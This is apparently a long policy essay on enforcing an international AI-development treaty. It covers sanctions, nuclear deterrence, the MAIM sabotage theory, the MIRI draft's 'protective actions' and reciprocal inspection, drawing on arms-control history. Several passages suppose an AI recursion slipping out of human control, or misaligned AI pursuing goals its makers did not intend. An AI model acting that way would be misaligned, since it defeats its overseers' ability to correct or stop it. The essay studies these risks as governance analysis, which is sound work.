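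Even a less important economy can withstand heavy sanctions, as Russia did when it was still fighting three years after invading Ukraine. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut its main banks out of the international payments system and stopped selling it advanced chips. They restricted Russian energy more slowly because they needed it. Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe, where the price peaked that August at more than ten times its usual level. The Russian economy shrank by a little over 1% in 2022 and then grew for two years, helped by war spending and trade with China.

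The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia and probably slowed its arms industry. They still failed as a deterrent, because the Russian government valued its war aims more than what it was losing.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make other states reluctant to use force against the countries that have them. In March 2022, President Biden refused to send American forces into Ukraine because he said a direct fight between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. NATO members sent weapons instead, and for a long time they limited how far Ukraine could fire some of them into Russia.

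But nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In May 2025 India bombed sites in Pakistan, which has roughly as many warheads as India does. A month later Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy some of Russia's long-range bombers at their airfields. Neither attack led to nuclear war. Ukraine had less to lose than a country at peace, though, because Russia had already invaded it and could not do much more to it by conventional means.

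Even a small chance of a nuclear response could deter an attacker. Destroying a large American or Chinese data centre would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders would have to decide within minutes whether this was the start of a larger attack. If the attacker put the chance of nuclear war at 2% and its cost at $300 trillion, the expected cost would be $6 trillion. A government would have to be very worried about the AI in that data centre to accept this.

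### India and North Korea

India and North Korea both have nuclear weapons but no veto. Both went against what most other states wanted, but their experiences afterwards were very different.

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. The Security Council unanimously told India and Pakistan, which tested two weeks later, to stop their weapons programmes, but it imposed no sanctions. American law required the United States to impose its own. Congress began making exemptions within two months, partly because American farmers feared losing wheat sales to Pakistan, and President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear technology, was created in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. In 2008 it allowed its members to sell India reactors and fuel, even though India had never signed the Non-Proliferation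 Treaty.

The United States came to want India as a partner against China more than it wanted to punish India. No one vetoed anything on India's behalf, and India made no serious threats. In the deterrence condition, p × r × L > G, r (the chance that others act) was low, but none of this section's four barriers caused that.

Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions on North Korea, with Chinese and Russian votes, until they covered most of its exports. The sanctions hurt, but North Korea kept its weapons. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed a further round. In March 2024, while it was firing North Korean shells at Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions. Eleven countries later set up their own monitoring team, without a UN mandate. The sanctions are still legally in force, since removing them would need a resolution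 that any permanent member could veto. So a state without a veto may be able to get a permanent member to use its veto for it in return for something, but that member can later withdraw its protection.

Both countries depend on foreign chips, which is what matters for an AI treaty. India's warheads would make it very dangerous to bomb an Indian data centre, but they wouldn't force Nvidia to supply the chips for one. An embargo could therefore work against a nuclear-armed state that has no chip industry, as long as the suppliers wanted to enforce it. India's history gives some reason to doubt that they would.

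### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Great powers have broken arms treaties before. In the worst known case, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that look after its official documents, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation may complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The final text left out a suggestion, made during the negotiations, that permanent members give up their veto over such investigations.

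At about the time the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said the following year that it suspected a weapons accident, but it couldn't prove this.

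Proof came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. In the deterrence condition, p was now close to one. The American and British governments still raised the matter only privately, because they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over German reunification and nuclear arms and did not want to weaken him. Neither government complained to the Security Council, and nobody imposed sanctions for the violation. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The three governments agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. In the 2020s, the American government still concluded in its compliance reports that Russia had an offensive programme.

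The convention's complaint procedure went unused until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme on Ukrainian territory. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon allegations* that Security Council members did not find the evidence convincing. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the Russian delegate complained that Western countries think the law does not apply to them. His evidence was bad, but he had a point about the procedure, because any of the three Western permanent members could have vetoed the investigation even if the evidence had been good.

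### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other for the thirteen years the treaty provided, until 2001.

According to the American government, Russia was flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by 2008. American officials raised this with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and later said the missile's range was just under the limit. Russia had deployed the missile by 2017. The United States put two Russian companies on its trade blacklist that December and left the treaty in August 2019. Less than three weeks later, it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. According to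 Scher and colleagues, Russia formally stopped observing the limits in 2025.

This response was stronger than the one to the Soviet biological programme, but it was a strange punishment. The sanctions on two arms manufacturers did Russia very little harm. The main consequence was that the United States became free to build the same kind of missile. That was a loss for Russia, but Russia also got rid of a treaty its leaders had complained about for years.

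Eleven years passed between Russia's first tests of a banned cruise missile and the end of the INF Treaty. The delay was tolerable because a few dozen extra cruise missiles did not give Russia a decisive lead. In an AI breakout, other states might have only months to respond.

### The deterrence condition for a great power

In the earlier calculation for a chip-importing state, r was simply a number. For a great power it needs some explanation, because other governments have to weigh what they would gain by acting against what the violator would do to them. Let D be the harm that they expect from the breakout if nobody stops it, e the chance that a particular measure stops it, and R the retaliation they expect for using that measure. They act only when

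e × D > R

The violator doesn't know exactly how dangerous the others think the breakout is, so r is its estimate of the probability that this inequality holds. Against a small state with no allies, R is close to zero, so even mild concern is enough to satisfy the inequality.

The measures most likely to work against a great power also provoke the most retaliation. The table gives invented figures, in billions of dollars. The last column, R divided by e, is the minimum harm others would have to expect for the measure to be worth using.

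| Measure | L (violator's loss) | e (chance it stops the breakout) | R (expected retaliation) | Minimum D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chips and chipmaking tools | 300 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Near-total trade embargo | 1,000 | 0.2 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Strike on data centres | 2,000 | 0.6 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

These are minimums. A government that could justify an embargo might still prefer the milder ban.

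Suppose now that the violator expects to gain 500 from a breakout, which is low for something that might bring world dominance, and puts the chance of detection in time at 0.9. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the others will do nothing, a 50% chance that they will only ban chips and a 30% chance of an embargo. It doesn't believe in the strike at all. Its expected loss is

0.9 × (0.5 × 300 + 0.3 × 1,000) = 405

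which is less than 500, so it goes ahead. The violation would be very likely to come to light, and the available punishments include some that would cost far more than 500. Neither fact is enough, because the violator doubts that anyone will use them.

Better inspection barely helps, because even certain detection would raise the violator's expected loss only to 450. The expected loss would rise more if other governments took the danger more seriously. If the violator put the chance of an embargo at 60% and the chance of a chip ban at 40%, its expected loss would be 648 and it would comply. The debate over whether superintelligence is dangerous therefore directly affects enforcement as well as the decision to sign a treaty.

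The table also treats the rest of the world as one government. But each country would bear its own share of the retaliation, while every country would benefit from stopping the breakout. The Dutch might think an embargo well worth it for the world as a whole and still hope that another country would impose it.

### Great powers that keep their treaties

This may seem too pessimistic, because great powers keep most of their treaties most of the time, and rarely because of threats. *On Compliance* (Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, *International Organization*, 1993) argues that governments comply because they negotiate treaties to suit their interests, find it easier to follow a settled rule than to keep reconsidering it, and generally feel obliged to keep their promises. When they fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to carry it out, or they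 need more time. Chayes and Chayes thought that treaty drafters wasted effort on sanctions, since states rarely use them and they seldom work. They preferred openness, practical help and patient discussion of disputes.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was because states mostly sign treaties that ask them to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. A country with no plans to put weapons on the seabed can comply with a ban on them indefinitely. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would do without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it. On this view, a good record with shallow treaties is very weak evidence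 that a deep one would hold.

The INF Treaty fits neither argument perfectly. It was deep, since both sides destroyed an entire class of missiles they had recently spent a lot of money building, yet they did so on schedule and without threats of sanctions. Chayes and Chayes could fairly claim this as a success. But the Soviet leaders who signed the treaty wanted it, and when later Russian leaders wanted such missiles again, neither a sense of obligation nor several years of talks stopped them.

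An AI treaty like the MIRI draft would be very deep, because the American and Chinese governments would have to shut down the most valuable work of some of their most valuable companies, possibly for decades. The general record of treaty compliance therefore gives little reason to expect compliance with this one, and Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument here, with one important exception. If both governments came to share MIRI's fear of superintelligence, each would mainly need to know that the other wasn't building it. Punishment would then matter much less, and the kind of openness that Chayes and Chayes recommended would matter much more.

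## Deterring a rival by the threat of sabotage

Sanctions may be very expensive for a violator and still leave it with the AI it wanted, whereas sabotage could take that AI away. A government that expected a rival to wreck its project before completion might never start. The rival would not need anyone's vote to act.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

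### How MAIM is meant to work

Suppose an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of it, it might help them track China's missile submarines or build a working missile defence, and China would lose its nuclear deterrent. If they lose control of it, the AI could threaten everyone, including China. The Chinese government therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it believes people can control superintelligence. An American government watching a Chinese project would have the same reason.

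Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a world-class researcher and a hundred times as fast. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of progress into a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close. They also think whoever started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it.

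Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, because a government has to know about a recursion before it can stop one. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and military strikes on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. They expect that strikes would probably be unnecessary.

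They also argue that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, without any treaty. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, rivals already spy on each other, and any great power would act to stop another from gaining the means to dominate it. On this view, governments only have to recognise the situation they are in, though they should also help maintain it by telling each other what they would respond to and how, building data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other.

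MAIM looks more like a policy that governments could adopt than one they already follow, so the claim that it already exists is doubtful. Vulnerability to sabotage deters a government only if the government expects a rival to attack. Yet *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have talked openly about how much a recursion could speed up AI development. If they thought this would bring a Chinese attack on their data centres, they would presumably be quieter about it.

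The threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if each government can see the other's progress and both know which act would bring a response. The target has to stay vulnerable, and the response has to arrive before the breakout succeeds. The rival must also believe the threat, and believe that backing down will end the sabotage.

### Seeing a rival's progress

Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may find it harder to watch each other's AI progress than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. Outsiders can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek-R1 surprised them when it came out in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. At least a dozen American companies work on frontier models, some at several sites, so a foreign service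 has a lot to watch. Either government could spread false information to look further behind than it was. A spy who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its secrets too, so the espionage that MAIM relies on could make a crisis worse.

A government could wrongly suspect a rival of a breakout or miss a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, American officials see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it is racing to superintelligence. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Missing a real breakout seems so much worse than a false alarm that a frightened government may tolerate many false alarms.

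A small change to the earlier calculation suggests how many. There, other states acted when the chance of success (e) times the harm from the breakout (D) exceeded the retaliation (R). If they are unsure whether a breakout is happening at all, and put the probability at b, they act when

b × e × D > R

The previous section's invented figures for a strike on data centres were 0.6 for e and $6,000 billion for R. A government that put D at $100,000 billion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, would strike once b passed 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten of the projects it bombed would be harmless. Arnold adds that each side can work this out about the other, which gives both a reason to attack first.

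Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear and bad intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a government with sabotage plans ready can do more damage over a false alarm than one without them. Their better reply is that the threat of sabotage gives both sides a reason to accept inspection. A company that can show its chips are only serving ordinary customers is less likely to lose those chips to sabotage.

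### The red line and the time to respond

A recursion is sensible to forbid, but it has no clear beginning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI companies. Researchers might go from checking everything these agents do to checking a tenth of it, and later only the results. Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous research, which comes at the end of this process. A rival might be too late if it waited until then, but if it acted earlier, it would be attacking something its own companies were also doing.

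Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. But very few people would notice when a company stopped needing its human researchers, whereas everyone notices when the power grid goes down.

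David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, objected to MAIM on the grounds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. Even a few months may not be much time, because spies have to find the recursion, officials have to believe them, and a leader has to decide what to do. Escalating step by step makes war less likely, but it takes longer than going straight to a strike and so uses up some of the time available to respond.

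### Keeping data centres vulnerable

This condition holds best at present. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could interfere during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

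The threat of sabotage might not deter rivals for long. If better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model on far fewer chips, they could use a smaller data centre, which would be much easier to hide or bury.

MAIM also leads to some odd advice about security. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but they think that trying to keep out a superpower would be futile and would alarm rivals. An American government seems unlikely to tell its AI companies to make their security good enough to stop terrorists but not a rival superpower.

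### Why a threatened state might race anyway

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. In an argument that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they said that a state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on.

The deterrence condition p × r × L > G does not quite fit this case, because successful sabotage removes the gain G. Let s be the chance that sabotage stops the project in time, and let K be whatever a failed attempt costs the state apart from the prize itself, such as wasted money, ruined data centres and worse relations with its neighbours. The state holds back when

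s × K > (1 − s) × G

or, rearranged, when s > G / (G + K). The table uses invented figures in billions of dollars.

| G (gain from a breakout) | K (cost of a failed attempt) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

Rehman and his colleagues in effect say that K is close to zero. That seems too low, because a failed bid for superintelligence would waste an enormous amount of money and might destroy data centres that were earning revenue. But K would have to be very large to make up for unreliable sabotage. A rival could increase K by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but it could then expect more retaliation.

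A more extreme version of the objection is that a successful breakout might bring unlimited wealth and security, whereas starting a nuclear war gains a country nothing worth having if the enemy can destroy it in return. If the gain from a breakout is unlimited, racing is better than restraint no matter how likely sabotage is, and attacking a rival is better than waiting for it to win, so there is no stable balance in which both sides hold back. In the formula, the required s approaches 100% as G grows without limit.

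This argument proves too much. If the prize were infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be infinitely valuable, and every government would already be spending everything it had on AI. Anyone who counts unlimited wealth as a possible outcome should also count human extinction, and the sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss has no definite value. Still, the last row of the table shows that even a finite prize causes trouble if it is very large compared with K.

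Fear of losing control would lower G, but perhaps not enough. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of catastrophe above 10% to avoid falling behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that pursued dominance whatever the consequences, though they do not believe a state would do so if it expected a strong response. The threat would make such a state spend money on protection and could steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it hardened its data centres and refused to talk, other governments would at least know its intentions.

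This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but deterrence has failed by that point and the saboteur has to keep succeeding. If each attempt at a breakout independently has a 90% chance of failing, the rival has a better than even chance of succeeding by its seventh attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept something like this, since they do not mean the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will buy time for inspections and perhaps for a joint off-switch.

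### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The lower rungs of the ladder are fairly believable. If covert sabotage had a 30% chance of stopping a breakout and would provoke $60 billion of retaliation, it would be worth trying against any breakout expected to do more than $200 billion of harm. For the ban on chips and chipmaking tools in the previous section, that threshold was $1,000 billion. Intelligence agencies also do this sort of thing already, and Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably say that the agencies need little encouragement to prepare for more.

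Threats to strike are much harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues expect politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

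The crisis supports both sides of this argument. President Kennedy accepted a serious risk of nuclear war, but he rejected an air strike on the missiles and chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leaders time to back down. He also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A better parallel may be China's own nuclear programme. The American government considered attacking it in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Since the United States was unwilling to bomb China before it had nuclear weapons, its threat to bomb a great power that has hundreds of them is not very convincing.

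Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The RAND critics had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, so sabotaging it would be self-defence.

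In a chapter for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country that lost the race to superintelligence could still defend itself and would have much less reason to risk nuclear war to stop the winner. That would make MAIM less credible but also less necessary, at least if the winner can control its AI.

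Even a believable threat may fail if the target expects the sabotage to continue after it has complied. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters in any case. But the secrecy that makes sabotage easier to get away with than a strike also makes it harder to convince the target that the sabotage has ended. A government that has shut down its recursion and still finds its data centres breaking down cannot tell whether it is having bad luck or its rival is still at work. The rival would also have a commercial reason to continue, since the same methods would hold back AI products that threaten nobody.

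### Deterrence and misaligned AI

Sabotage might keep one country from dominating another but do little about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build AI as capable as the best humans increases this danger because it favors speed over safety. They mainly recommend cooperation, but say that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could also be an alternative to racing.

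It seems uncertain whether the threat of sabotage would make AI safer. It would give researchers more time to work on safety if it persuaded a government to slow down or let inspectors in, but less if the government hid its project and tried to finish before anyone noticed. A developer that suspects tampering may also be unable to trust its own safety tests. And a company could build a misaligned AI without setting off recursive self-improvement or trying to dominate anyone, and so might never cross MAIM's red line.

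Two of the three RAND critics have proposed other policies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack. But it would still be at risk from a misaligned superintelligence, and its resilience would not make a rival obey a treaty.

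Rendall and colleagues, who worry more about losing control of AI, advise the United States to work on safety alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. They do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, threatening its data centres now might push China into the race that the threat was meant to deter.

### Protective actions in the MIRI draft agreement

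Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes a threat much like MAIM's. Since the Executive Council cannot discipline the United States or China, Article XII is the draft's only remaining way to act against either. It lets any party take "protective actions", from cyber operations to military strikes, against a state that is trying, or about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the limits. The target can be a member, a former member or a state that never joined.

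A government needs credible evidence before acting, and it is supposed to treat these measures as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder steps such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not seize territory or overthrow the target's government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. It must also state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must end the action if the other members certify that the banned work has ended or if the target gives up the chips involved.

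In return, members promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate for it. Read literally, this means the United States would have agreed in advance not to retaliate if China bombed an illegal American training run.

The treaty would meet several of the conditions that are hard to meet under MAIM. Inspectors at declared data centres would give each government a much better view of the other's work. A training run above 10^24 operations is a far clearer red line than a recursion. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which might clear up some false alarms before anyone acted. The rules on ending a protective action would also give the target a reason to back down.

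The treaty does less to make the threat believable. Scher and colleagues call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", but their precedents for attacks all involve targets without nuclear weapons: the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. Abecassis himself had argued earlier in 2025 that sabotage under MAIM would not harm a determined rival enough to deter it, and the wording of a treaty does not change how much harm sabotage would do.

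The legal basis is also shaky. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this covers attacks that have not happened yet, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A state that signed the treaty has arguably consented to protective actions in advance, but a state that never signed has neither consented nor promised not to retaliate.

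### What a nuclear-armed target would do

Suppose China had good evidence of a banned American training run, tried the milder steps and then destroyed the data centre. The American government could say that the evidence was false or the strike disproportionate. Its promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the treaty's requirements, and no court or council could settle whether this one did. The promise would also matter only after the United States had broken the treaty's most important limit, and a government willing to do that might break the promise too.

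The United States might retaliate against Chinese data centres. If the exchange ended there, both countries would have less AI computing power than before, which would bring the world closer to the treaty's aim. China has far less computing power, so it has much less to lose. For the same reason, an American government considering a first strike would have to consider how many of its own data centres China could hit in return.

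The conflict might not end there. The previous section put the expected cost of a strike at $6,000 billion by assuming a 2% chance of nuclear war. Article XII might reduce that chance a little, since a public statement of limited aims could reassure the target's leaders, but even a 1% chance would leave an expected cost of $3,000 billion. A covert cyber operation would be much less dangerous, although the attacker would have to announce it as soon as security permitted and so lose much of its deniability.

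A small state that hid a cluster of imported chips would be in a far weaker position under Article XII than a great power. Sanctions would probably work before anyone considered force. If they didn't, a raid might have an 80% chance of success and provoke perhaps $5 billion of retaliation. It would then be worthwhile against any breakout expected to do more than about $6 billion of harm, whereas the threshold for the strike on a great power is $10,000 billion. A small state would give up very little by promising not to retaliate, since it could hardly do so anyway. In principle it could also use the article against an American data centre, but it would be relying entirely on the United States to keep the same promise.

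The draft also tries to limit breakouts by states that leave. A departing member must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. The United States or China could refuse, and the other members would again have to rely on Article XII.

Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that would not require an attack. The two powers could install killswitches in each other's data centres, use chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them, or move important facilities to third countries that could seize them. A killswitch would be faster than a missile and would not kill anyone, so its owner might really use it. But either government could use it in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, to shut down much of the other's economy. Neither is likely to accept a killswitch unless it fears superintelligence more than it fears its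 rival. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of the draft and kept to what they call minimal deterrence.

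## Reciprocal inspection between rivals

A government that catches its rival breaking an AI treaty can respond without attacking anyone, by restarting its own AI programme. Two rivals could try to rely on this threat alone. Each would admit the other's inspectors and stay within the limits as long as the other did. If one cheated or expelled the inspectors, the other could restart its programme without permission from a court or the Security Council.

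The threat to resume AI development is easier to believe than the threat of sanctions or sabotage, because a government that resumes is mostly doing what it wanted to do anyway. This makes r high in the deterrence condition, p × r × L > G. L is the value to the cheater of the other side's restraint. The weak point is p, because resuming helps only if the rival discovers the cheating early enough.

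### How Washington and Moscow inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987. Some earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count, but the INF missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s American negotiators therefore asked to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet government refused. The Americans eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have used the visits to study American radar and stealth technology.

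Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the negotiators got around this problem after 1985. The Americans proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Under the final treaty, American inspectors lived beside a factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Americans knew that this system could miss some violations. The Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly because outsiders would see how badly the generals ran things.

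The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which took effect in 1994, covered long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could make 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. At certain sites, inspectors stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

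Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 without that permanent watch. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year each government gave the other a detailed account of its nuclear forces. It also reported changes in between, for example within 48 hours after a missile left the factory. Inspectors checked samples of what the other side had declared. NTI's *New START Treaty* gives the annual quota as 18 inspections, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could count the warheads on one missile. The hosts could cover each warhead separately, so that the inspectors learned the number but not the design.

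Both governments used nearly all of these inspections. Each carried out all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Rose Gottemoeller, then the department's acting head of arms control, told reporters that the Americans tended to announce an inspection within a day of a Russian announcement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, none of them after March 2020. Nine years at the maximum rate would come to 324 inspections.

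### How New START broke down

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that American travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from visiting. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

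In response, the State Department said in June 2023 that it would withhold the same data and notifications as Russia and stop Russian inspections in the United States. It did not announce that it would deploy more warheads. Russia had promised to keep to the limits, and the American government mostly believed it. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* reports that in January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits in 2024, though it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

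The limits remained in force for almost six years after the inspections stopped, and Russia seems to have more or less kept to them until at least the end of 2024. This is encouraging, but it probably has more to do with nuclear weapons than with treaties. Satellites could still photograph the silos and bomber bases, and a few dozen extra warheads, like Russia's extra cruise missiles, would not have given either country a decisive lead, whereas a secret AI programme might.

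Russia also ended the inspections because of a war, although neither side was accusing the other of having too many warheads. A crisis over Taiwan could end AI inspections in the same way, even if both countries were complying with the treaty.

### Inspection in one direction

Most countries accept nuclear inspections without any right to inspect in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must place all their civilian nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, which are accounting rules and inspections meant to show that nobody is diverting it to bombs. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, the same five that hold a Security Council veto, and does not require safeguards from them. Each has made a voluntary offer, under which its government lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA chooses a few. The government can take a facility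 off the list.

President Johnson offered to accept inspections of American civilian nuclear facilities in 1967, while diplomats were still negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. His offer spread that burden a little, but it was never meant to limit the American weapons programme, which only the treaties with Moscow restrained.

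If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, inspectors could go wherever there were chips in the United Arab Emirates, while the United States would choose which of its data centres to show them. The MIRI draft agreement is stricter with the great powers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since it would also put American and Chinese data centres under continuous monitoring. Dependent states might accept inspections to get chips, but the United States and China would have to accept them because each wants to see what the other is doing.

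### When openness is dangerous

Rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arms races are expensive and inspection can reveal cheating. Coe and Vaynman think the main reason is that inspectors learn too much. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also sees how well it is defended. A treaty therefore needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or arm more effectively. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements, and then the rivals cannot make a deal even if both would benefit from one.

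Their model also implies that if inspections gave away nothing of military value, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would reveal cheating as soon as it began, so the victim would be no worse off than without a treaty. This is a little too optimistic for an AI pause, because the victim would have shut down its own research and would need time to restart it.

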